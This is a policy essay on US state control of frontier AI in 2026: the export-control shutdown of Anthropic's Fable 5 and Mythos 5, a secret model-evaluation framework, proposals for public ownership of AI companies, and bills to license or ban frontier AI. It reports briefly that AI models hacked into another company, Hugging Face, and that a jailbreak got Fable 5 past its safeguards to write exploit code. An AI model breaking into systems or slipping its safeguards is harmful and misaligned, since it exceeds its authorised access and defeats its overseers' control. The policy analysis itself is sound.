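On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Mythos 5 had relatively few safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic described Fable 5 at launch as a Mythos-class model "made safe for general use".

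Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. A legal alert on Mondaq called the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. A section of the administration's June 2 order had ruled out licensing the release of models, but only under that section, and ten days later the administration used a different authority to much the same effect.

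The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. It later confirmed that Amazon researchers had written a report on the technique. The researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

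Anthropic complied but objected strongly. It said that the flaws shown in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also argued that no safeguard on the market was perfect, so recalling every model with a narrow weakness would halt new releases by every company. Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe models under a law with a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the directive did not meet that standard.

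The restriction ended in stages, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On June 26 the government allowed a group of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed the decision.

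Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic had also kept testing the older models and found that every one it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. According to the company, researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

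The Commerce Department dropped its license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The company promised to give the government earlier access to models with important new abilities and to their safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, set up teams to work on shared government priorities, and provide computing power for government tests. Some of this continued work the two had done together for nearly two years, so it is hard to tell how much the government gained. Still, the June order had made early access voluntary, and Anthropic expanded that access while the compulsory license requirement was keeping its best product off the market.

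The directive also affected companies that had not prompted it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed a way to check users' nationality.

### A framework nobody outside could read

The June order gave officials until August 1 to design the voluntary process, but the government was already examining new models. It worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google said on July 21 that it had given officials early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, according to Forlini (2026) in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

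The White House announced on August 3 that it had met the deadline, but would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Policymakers had expected to see the framework, because the order had classified only the hacking tests and the threshold. The framework was supposed to cover things such as how the government would protect a company's secrets while it had the model, and which trusted partners would get early access.

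Staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies discussed it at the White House the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies there agreed to the arrangement, though only a handful were in the room for that part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

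In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that keeping the framework secret helps the large companies that have seen it, and notes that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

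On September 29 the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", along with an accord with the industry. At the announcement, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. The stated policy had not changed since June, but in practice three leading developers had now given the government access to new models before releasing them. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives had come to believe officials expected this of them.

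The measures belong to different stages of state control, and only one of them was compulsory.

| Measure | Stage of state control | Could the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Visibility | Yes |
| NSA use of Mythos Preview | A limited form of operational integration | Yes |
| June order and August framework | Visibility, and a say in who gets early access | Yes |
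| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Conditional permission | No |
| Anthropic's commitments in June | Visibility, with some operational integration through joint research | Formally yes, but refusing might have prolonged the restriction |

Trump's approach was closer to soft nationalization than Biden's reporting requirement had been, even though most of it was voluntary and Biden's requirement was mandatory. In June officials decided what would happen to one company's models in a letter that gave no details, and in August they kept the general rules private.

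### What Anthropic gave away by withholding Mythos

The Cairo Review claims that Anthropic conceded the case for state control by withholding Mythos Preview. This claim rests partly on the system Anthropic built around the model, in which the company chose the users, monitored them and coordinated with the government. Officials who wanted control could ask to run that system rather than invent their own.

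The government gained some control over who could use Anthropic's Mythos models between April and June 2026. In April, Anthropic and its partners decided who could use Mythos Preview. The June executive order offered the government a role in choosing the trusted partners for future models. By the end of June, Anthropic needed official approval before American organizations could use Mythos 5 again, and it was still coordinating with the government over which other partners to readmit.

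But the government treated the two kinds of model differently from what the concession argument would predict. It left Anthropic in control of Mythos Preview, which the company had called too dangerous for general release, and became a user of it. It acted in June, after Anthropic had put Fable 5 on general sale and declared it safe. Anthropic's earlier warning may explain this. People knew that Fable 5 was safe only as long as its safeguards held, so a report that someone had gotten around them was more alarming than it would have been for another model.

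It is also strange to call this a concession, because Anthropic was openly asking for the government to have the power to block unsafe models. The government got a version of that power, but without the law, published standards or right to a fair hearing that Anthropic had wanted with it. This is a real drawback of warning a government that has no suitable law, because officials who feel they must act will use whatever authority they have.

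Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone would hardly have prevented government intervention. If criminals had used it to shut down a bank or a power grid, demand for government control would have been much stronger, and Anthropic would have had less influence over the result.

### Whether officials responded to the warning or the model

Hacking ability is easier to measure than most of the dangers people attribute to AI, because a tester can give a model some software and see whether the model can break into it. Officials could therefore check Anthropic's claims about Mythos themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing Mythos Preview in April, and the June order based its threshold on the government's own tests rather than developers' claims.

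Britain could also learn about the model's dangers through its own testing. In the weeks before the launch, its AI Security Institute, the US government and several private groups tried to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. Together with Anthropic's staff, they spent thousands of hours on this work, which shows testers what a model can do when its safeguards fail, whatever its maker tells the public. A government can therefore learn of a danger without a public warning. The institute still needed Anthropic to give it access to the unreleased model, but such private disclosure matters less once a model is on sale. Findings by Amazon's researchers, not by Anthropic, led to the June directive.

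The timing of the executive order doesn't show whether officials were responding to Anthropic's warning or to Mythos's abilities. They began considering the order after Mythos appeared, but Anthropic had announced the abilities and the warning together. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at Jenner & Block, connects the order to reports of what the new models could do. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes it as an attempt to strengthen defenses after models like Mythos had revealed shocking vulnerabilities. Officials could have acted for the reasons given in both accounts without believing anything about AI that they couldn't test.

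The Fable 5 restriction is harder to explain by capability alone. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, officials restricted its model for something GPT-5.5 could do without a jailbreak, but left GPT-5.5 on sale. The analyst firm Constellation Research suggested in *Anthropic shuts down Fable 5, Mythos 5* that Anthropic's constant talk of danger might have "backfired". That is plausible, because officials who had heard for two months that the underlying model was uniquely good at hacking would probably assume the worst when they learned of a bypass.

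The restriction may have had other causes, though, and the comparisons come from the company that wanted it lifted. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so a more complete jailbreak would have given the public abilities that no rival product offered. Officials may have acted before they knew how complete this one was. The administration had also been fighting Anthropic since February. The warning may well have made officials quicker to act against Fable 5, but the government never published its evidence, and nobody outside it can say how much difference the warning made.

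Officials would probably have started reviewing frontier models in 2026 even if Anthropic had not warned of the danger in April. Their reviews soon extended to OpenAI and Google. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed three similar break-ins by its own models. Without Anthropic's warning, the White House might have begun its work that summer, in response to these break-ins and with less time to consult anyone.

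## Proposals for public ownership of AI companies, 2026

On June 4, 2026, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, wrote in a post that the leaders of AI companies were inviting nationalization by comparing AI to nuclear weapons, predicting that it would destroy huge numbers of jobs, and racing to build it anyway.

Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, had made a similar prediction in March, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, though his did not mention catastrophe. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, he said the government would nationalize Silicon Valley's technology if the industry took everyone's white-collar job and also failed the military.

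Whether Sacks was right depends partly on why people called for public ownership in 2026. They cited fear of catastrophe, job losses, a fair share of the wealth, rivalry with China, and the rescue of failing firms. Of these, only fear of catastrophe is the kind of warning about AI danger that the critics' argument concerns.

### Sanders and the 50% stake

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont made the most ambitious formal proposal. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on June 18, would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock, on the largest AI companies. The shares would go into a public fund worth about $7 trillion at current valuations, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A 5% annual dividend would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Companies with other lines of business would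 have to split off their AI operations so that the public received a share of them.

A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

Sanders announced the plan in a New York Times article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, which is mostly about property. He argued that companies had trained their models on books, songs, computer code and conversations without permission or payment, so the public should share in the proceeds, as Norwegians and Alaskans do with oil. He mentioned catastrophe in only one sentence, where he wrote of a "very real fear" that AI smarter than humans could come to function independently. In June he also cited threats to jobs, privacy and mental health, and said Americans needed the ability to slow AI down.

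Sanders also objected that a handful of billionaires were deciding everyone's future. This complaint doesn't fit neatly under any of the five reasons, and someone who thought AI was perfectly safe could share it. In September, he addressed the danger of superintelligence in a separate bill to ban it.

### Trump's partnership and OpenAI's offer

On June 5, the day after Sacks's post, Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in leading AI companies. He described this as making the public "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He said he had been discussing this with the companies, which surprised some of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*.

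Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman had been pressing the idea of public stakes in AI companies on the administration for a year, and that people in the industry had discussed stakes of 1% to 5%. OpenAI had also publicly proposed a "public wealth fund" to give every citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. In one version, AI companies would donate shares to start the fund, according to the Miami Herald. Sanders quoted OpenAI's proposal and a similar one from Anthropic in support of his own.

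In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5% of the company. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) cites an estimate of $42.6 billion for that stake, based on OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted other AI companies to do the same. He said the aim was to give Americans more of the gains from AI, but Sebastian Mallaby, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, raised the possibility that he was trying to win friends in Washington. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

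Trump's position was still vague in the autumn. In an interview with TIME on September 28, he said he would not nationalize the leading AI companies. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He said the Intel stake had earned the government about $60 billion. He also repeated that regulation could put AI companies out of business.

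That combination fits poorly with Sacks's argument, because an official who saw AI as a kind of nuclear weapon would be unlikely to oppose regulating it while hoping to profit from its sale. Trump talked about AI companies much as he talked about Intel, as a good investment that the government had been slow to make.

His administration was already taking stakes in other technology companies. In July the Commerce Department announced $874 million for seven semiconductor companies in return for a "minority, non-controlling equity stake" in each, as Nazzaro (2026) reports in *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*. The largest award, up to $300 million, was for the chip maker GlobalFoundries. The department cited a better return for taxpayers, jobs and American leadership in chips, and there had been no warnings that these companies might threaten human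 survival.

### Ackerman's case for seizure

A column by the journalist Spencer Ackerman comes much closer to what Sacks described. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), published on the news site Zeteo on October 30, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left to oligarchs. Ackerman cited Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Ackerman was appalled that people like Hubinger believed AI was this dangerous and continued to work on it. He also expected AI to decimate white-collar jobs, so his column has all the elements of Sacks's post.

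Ackerman was less sure that the warnings were true. He noted that many people suspect AI companies of predicting the apocalypse to raise their share prices before going public. He wrote that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are building an extinction machine or committing fraud, and he thought either was a reason to take AI away from its owners. His argument would therefore still have applied to a company that kept quiet about extinction, though he would have had weaker quotations to support it.

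Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, partly because France had paid its industrialists generously when it nationalized their companies in the 1980s. In a longer version of the column, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he wrote that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take their companies.

It could not do that on its own, because the Act no longer lets the government requisition property. The Constitution also requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes. Ackerman worries about AI companies embedding themselves in what he calls the Security State, but his plan relies on a defense law that leaves much to the president, which is an odd way to keep AI out of that state's control. He might answer that voters can at least remove elected officials, and he describes the issue as one of sovereignty.

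### National champions and bailouts

In November the administration was planning to help AI companies without owning them. The Wall Street Journal reported on November 15 that the administration would soon name more than two dozen "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The aim was to persuade foreign buyers to choose American AI over Chinese AI (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*). The government would bundle chips, models and other products into packages that are easier to buy. An existing export program offers official advocacy, federal financing and faster license reviews for approved packages. Groups of companies had filed 78 applications by July.

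The reported plan involves no public ownership. It includes Anthropic, even though the Pentagon was still calling the company a supply chain risk. In this case, rivalry with China led officials to promote private companies rather than take them over.

In *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026), Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, wanted Congress to rule out a taxpayer rescue of AI companies in advance. He wrote that companies were borrowing heavily to build data centers, often through structures that hide who would bear the losses. According to Schiff, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 in a scandal, and AI-related companies lost $500 billion in value within six days. *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), from the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, also called on Congress to rule out a rescue in advance.

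Trump then intervened to restore Huang to his job, and Nvidia's shares rose sharply. Sanders and the economist Robert Reich warned that this could lead to a real bailout, according to Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026).

The government might be most likely to acquire a large stake in an AI company by rescuing it. When it rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it received almost 80% of the company. Officials could face a similar situation if investors lost confidence in an AI developer on which the armed forces or the banks had come to depend. Schiff's proposal, which he reached by thinking about debt, would prevent the government from acquiring a stake this way.

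### Sorting the reasons

| Proposal | Terms | Status | Main stated reason | Other stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | Half the stock of the largest AI companies, with votes | Introduced in June 2026; not enacted | Sharing wealth | Power of a few owners, jobs, catastrophe |
| Trump's partnership | Shares in leading companies, amount undecided | "I might", as of late September | Sharing wealth | None prominent |
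| OpenAI's offer | 5% of its stock, ideally matched by rivals | Reported in July; no deal by October | Sharing wealth | None prominent |
| Ackerman's seizure | Whole companies, without compensation | A columnist's proposal | Catastrophe | Power of a few owners, jobs |
| National champions | Help with exports; no reported stake | Planned in November | Rivalry with China | None prominent |
| Bailout | Public money if companies fail | Opponents want to rule it out in advance | Rescue | None prominent |

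The senator, the president and the company all gave sharing wealth as their main reason. Only Ackerman put the risk of catastrophe first, and he has no power to carry out his proposal. So the argument Sacks described was real, but people with influence were using a different one.

OpenAI deliberately invited public ownership when Altman asked for a small government stake in the company, perhaps hoping that it would make a larger one less likely. Sacks, by contrast, assumes in his post that companies were encouraging nationalization by accident through their own statements.

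His point about jobs has more support. Lichtenberg attributes Trump's change of position partly to growing unease about AI among Trump's voters. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, had been attacking AI companies on his show over job losses, copyright and the power of unelected technologists. Republicans in Congress had tried to restrain the industry over jobs and child safety, and the White House had stopped them each time. Shares for the public were a way for Trump to answer these complaints without regulating AI companies. There might have been fewer complaints if company heads had not kept predicting mass unemployment, though people who lose work to AI will notice even without such predictions.

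Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute provides the best evidence that warnings of catastrophe mattered too. In the institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he writes that talk of nationalization spread after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and again after Anthropic said that Claude Mythos was too powerful to release. But the second wave may have had other causes. Karp had predicted nationalization a month before anyone outside Anthropic and its partners was supposed to know about Mythos, and around the same time Altman mused that it might be better if building AGI were a government project. Both spoke in the aftermath of the Pentagon dispute.

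Fear of AI and the promise of wealth from it are also hard to separate completely, because both depend on believing that AI will be enormously powerful. A politician who hears that AI could either ruin humanity or multiply the economy may remember only the second part and ask for a share of the gains. The companies' claims about AI's power did encourage the proposals in this way, but promises of wealth without any warnings would have encouraged them just as much.

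### The missing experiment

A survey experiment could measure the effect that Sacks claimed. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a warning that AI might cause a catastrophe, a forecast of job losses, a forecast of great wealth, or nothing. They would then ask everyone about public ownership and, separately, about regulation. If the people who read the catastrophe warning wanted more regulation than those who read nothing, but no more public ownership, Sacks would be wrong about the effect of catastrophe warnings, at least on the public.

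No experiment of this kind appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The polls that politicians and journalists cited measure something else. For example, TIME told Trump that 71% of Americans opposed building data centers, but that opposition probably reflects concerns about electricity bills and local land use as well as any fear of AI. Axios called AI broadly unpopular, but people can dislike a technology without wanting the government to own it, and government ownership might even make them dislike it more.

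An experiment on voters would also leave out the most important audience, the officials who decide whether the government takes a stake in a company. Trump did not need majority support from voters to take a stake in Intel.

### How much control a stake would bring

The 5% stake OpenAI offered would have given the government a share of the profits and perhaps better access to the company's executives. It would not have given the government power to decide what the company trains or when it releases a model, because the other owners can normally outvote a 5% shareholder. The Commerce Department similarly describes its stakes in chip companies as "non-controlling".

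A small stake could even weaken control by giving the government a reason to leave a company alone. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion, and notes that the government would gain when the company grew. If officials ordered such a company to withdraw a dangerous model and its shares fell by a tenth, the government's stake would lose $6 billion in value. Officials might still give the order, but they would risk a loss that the government doesn't face now.

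Sanders's plan is different because half the votes are enough to block a decision. In his article, he also proposed giving the government as many seats on each company's board as the other owners. With an even split, the commission could stop a company from training a new model, but its votes alone couldn't make the company build one for the Pentagon. This arrangement is better suited to slowing AI down, which Sanders said was one of his aims, than to directing it. But the president would choose the commissioners, even if Congress drew up the list, and a president who wanted a national AGI project could look for seven people who agreed.

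Meanwhile, the government had influenced AI companies considerably without owning them. Trump helped decide who would run Nvidia. In June, officials forced Fable 5 offline, exercising more control over a model's release than a 5% stake in OpenAI would have given them.

### Objections and replies

Thierer objects to all of these proposals, both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright government ownership, and the "soft" kind, by which he means equity stakes and profit-sharing rather than control without ownership. His main argument is that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, and competing firms find out by trying them. A government that owned part of the industry would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to pursue, so political judgment would replace competition. He adds that government control of communications technology has historically threatened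 free speech.

Thierer's objection is strong against Ackerman's plan, under which there would be only one owner. It is weaker against a fund that holds the same percentage of every large company, because such a fund has no reason to favor one of them. Sanders points out that more than 100 sovereign wealth funds already exist, but his examples don't quite settle the matter. Norway's fund spreads its money over thousands of foreign companies and doesn't try to run them, while Sanders wants the commission to use its votes. Thierer's objection applies more strongly the more the commission uses them.

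In the Techdirt article, Mike Masnick objects less to sharing wealth than to Trump. He describes the proposed stakes as a president demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. He also asks how the money would reach the public and who would lose if AI shares fell. He notes that investors who had angrily opposed Biden's mild rules on AI were silent about a Republican president taking shares in private companies.

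Trump answered that the public would become very rich, and he could cite the Intel stake as evidence. That does not address the complaint about coercion. A company that depends on officials for export licenses and contracts, and has watched them try to ruin Anthropic, cannot treat a request for a 5% stake as an ordinary business proposal. One advantage of Sanders's approach over Trump's is that a law covering every company above a certain size would at least prevent officials from bargaining with each one separately.

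Sanders says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses, which is only partly right. Taxpayers could not lose money on the shares, because they would not have paid for them. But if the companies lost value, the fund would shrink, and so would the dividends people had come to rely on. Congress might then face pressure to support AI companies to protect the payments, which is the kind of rescue that Sanders opposes.

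People who share Sanders's aims disagree about the method. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) praises both democratic control and a wider distribution of the gains, but favors another way to achieve them. Thierer would rather use broad taxes or rules that apply to every industry. A tax could pay for the same $1,000 checks without making the government a shareholder. But it would not give the public a vote on what the companies build, which is half of Sanders's purpose.

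## Bills to ban, license or block frontier AI, 2025–2026

Some politicians wanted the public to own part of the AI industry, while others wanted to limit what the industry could build and sell. Critics fear that such limits would move the most advanced work into the government, which might still be free to build what companies could not. Whether a law would have this effect depends largely on whom it applies to, and several of the 2025 and 2026 bills are vague about that.

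### The nationalization clause

Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 on September 29, 2025. The bill would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the general threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. A company that refused could not release its model and would owe a fine of at least $1 million a day.

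The department would have limited power over releases, because a company would only have to cooperate to be allowed to release a model, even one that did badly in the tests.

The program's last task is to draft options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if artificial superintelligence "seems likely to arise". The senators did not define "likely" or say who decides, so the Energy Department could presumably start drafting as soon as its staff thought superintelligence was likely. But the department could only make proposals, and Congress would have to pass another law to nationalize a company.

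Of all the bills, this one and a later draft that copies its clause come closest to the critics' argument. The sponsors define superintelligence partly by its "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity" and list public ownership as one possible response. But the clause covers both "preventing" and "managing" superintelligence, so the department could propose taking over a company either to close its laboratory or to run it.

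Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, repeated the clause word for word in the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. She released it on March 18, 2026, after working on it with the White House, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026). Two days later the White House published its own framework, calling instead for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

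*The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, objects to having the Energy Department study nationalization, and even more to giving it the model weights. Hackers broke into the department's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant that makes parts for nuclear weapons. That record casts doubt on Aschenbrenner's claim that only the government can keep weights safe, although he had in mind a far more secure site than an ordinary federal network.

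The Energy Department is also not a neutral examiner, because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and, since November 2025, the Genesis Mission, the government's own AI research program. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the department request only what the testing program needs, but would not restrict what the department does with the weights afterwards.

Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, called the clause ominous. The sponsors answered such criticism by defending the need to consider extreme scenarios, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" and said the government needed to track national security risks, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). The critics would expect this shift from the bill's language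 about humanity to a more familiar reason for acting.

Some people who warn of extinction liked the bill. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls it an "exciting step" with only small problems. The institute has long argued that AI could kill everyone. If others who give such warnings are as relaxed about the nationalization clause, nationalization would not be an entirely unintended result of their efforts.

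### The power to block a model

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on July 23. It would require a company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for a yearly audit. The largest companies would also have to hire a private organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge at least every six months whether their precautions were adequate. The bill does not include nationalization or require licenses for AI models.

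Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers this the most promising proposal so far because the evaluators can change their methods as the technology changes. His think tank also attacked Blackburn's draft, so one can evidently oppose nationalization and still support compulsory safety checks.

The secretary of commerce could also order a company to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage. The model would have to cause the incident in one of several ways, such as helping to make a weapon or evading its developer's control. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after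 making new findings.

These orders amount to conditional permission, the second stage of state control, but with procedures that Anthropic did not get when the government restricted Fable 5. A company subject to an order could demand a hearing and see the evidence, and a court could overturn a final order. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one followed. A company might therefore lose a product for 45 days on preliminary evidence, compared with 18 days under the Fable 5 restriction.

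Obernolte and Trahan's bill would also bar any official, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's procedure. An official could still avoid the procedure by giving a different reason, such as access by foreigners.

Two provisions would give the government more freedom than other users. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the secretary could not stop a model because of the armed forces' lawful use of it. An order can also apply to only some users, so the secretary could forbid a company to sell a model to the public while the National Security Agency kept using it. The government would be the only customer while such an order lasted. Contractors would have to follow the same rules as other developers, but they could delay publishing a safety report on a confidential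 national security deployment if they gave it to the Commerce Department.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, would make a model much harder to block. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court instead of issuing an order itself. The court would decide without deferring to the department and would weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the company, its users and the public. The danger would have to be about as large as under the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The draft also requires outside evaluators but lets them certify themselves, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

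Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court would not have to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market. State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk either. Hashim also objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators, although Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks AI might fully take over its own improvement as early as next year.

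Hashim attributes these weaknesses to how the Trump administration has treated Anthropic. He quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the company is more afraid that officials will enforce rules against it than that they will be unable to enforce rules against everyone. If so, Anthropic wrote its safety bill partly out of fear of state control, and this weakened the bill's power to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic could also have written the same text for other reasons, since any company would prefer to be hard to regulate.

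Anthropic promised to rewrite part of its draft AI safety bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The company's head of federal affairs said the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted Congress to pass (statement in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

### The ban on superintelligence

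Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the strictest bill on September 3. The bill, which they summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban any "person or entity" from developing or deploying superintelligence and would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. The agency would monitor frontier models and oversee the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution.

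The ban could cover AI products already on sale. It applies to systems that match human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks" and to any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Frontier models already match skilled people at much programming and mathematics, so a strict regulator might decide that they meet the first definition.

The summary does not mention federal agencies. "Entity" could include them, but the sponsors compare the bill's prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which American law forbids private citizens to make but allows the government to make. The bill might likewise restrict private developers but not the government.

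| Bill | Main requirement for companies | Federal agencies and contractors | Who gains power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Join a testing program before release | Agencies not mentioned; contractors covered as developers | Energy Department | Referred to a Senate committee; not enacted |
| Blackburn's draft | Same program, among many other rules | Agencies named in some parts, such as job reporting | Energy Department and others | Discussion draft |
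| FRONTIER Act | Publish safety plans, hire auditors, obey emergency orders | Lawful federal activity exempt from the risk definition; contractors covered | Commerce Department and licensed evaluators | Referred to House committees; not enacted |
| Sanders and Casar | Build no superintelligence; pause advanced work | Not mentioned in the summary | New cabinet-level agency | Announced in September; not enacted |
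| Anthropic's draft | Hire self-certified evaluators | Hashim describes duties for companies only | Federal courts | Company draft, under revision |

American courts normally assume that the word "person" in a law does not include the government, so a law that regulates "persons" without mentioning federal agencies usually does not apply to them. A federal laboratory that trained its own model would therefore probably not have to join Hawley and Blumenthal's program, although a contractor that supplied a model to the Pentagon probably would.

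### How a ban could shift work to the state

Suppose three companies together employ 3,000 people to train frontier models on a million advanced chips, and the armed forces are among their customers. Congress then bans private developers from training any model above a certain capability level, but the law does not apply to federal laboratories.

The researchers can still do less advanced work, but a federal laboratory is now the only American employer that can legally offer them their old jobs. The chips can run smaller models, but their owners have lost one of the most profitable uses for them and may rent them to the government for less. A government that wants its own frontier program therefore no longer has to outbid domestic companies. It also has a new reason to start one, because the armed forces still want better models and can no longer buy them.

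If the law also binds federal agencies and everyone who works for them, the same people and chips become available, but nobody in the country can legally use them to train a frontier model. The armed forces still want such models, and officials can get them only by persuading Congress to change the law or by breaking it. The law has to cover contractors because otherwise the Pentagon could hire the three companies to train frontier models for the government.

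None of the five texts explicitly bans private developers while exempting the state. Sanders and Casar's bill could have that effect or could also bind the state, depending on how Congress defines "entity". The definition is urgent because federal laboratories might continue their work from the first day of the pause while companies had to stop.

### What a state program would need

Even the first version of the ban only makes a state program cheaper and removes the alternative. Officials would still need money, staff and a reason to start one.

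The thresholds in the FRONTIER Act give some idea of the cost. Its strictest tier is for companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, and the first round of Genesis Mission investments came to about 3% of that. Congress could afford the difference, which is small compared with the defense budget, but has shown little sign of wanting to pay it. Neither Hawley and Blumenthal's bill nor Blackburn's draft provides money even for the testing program.

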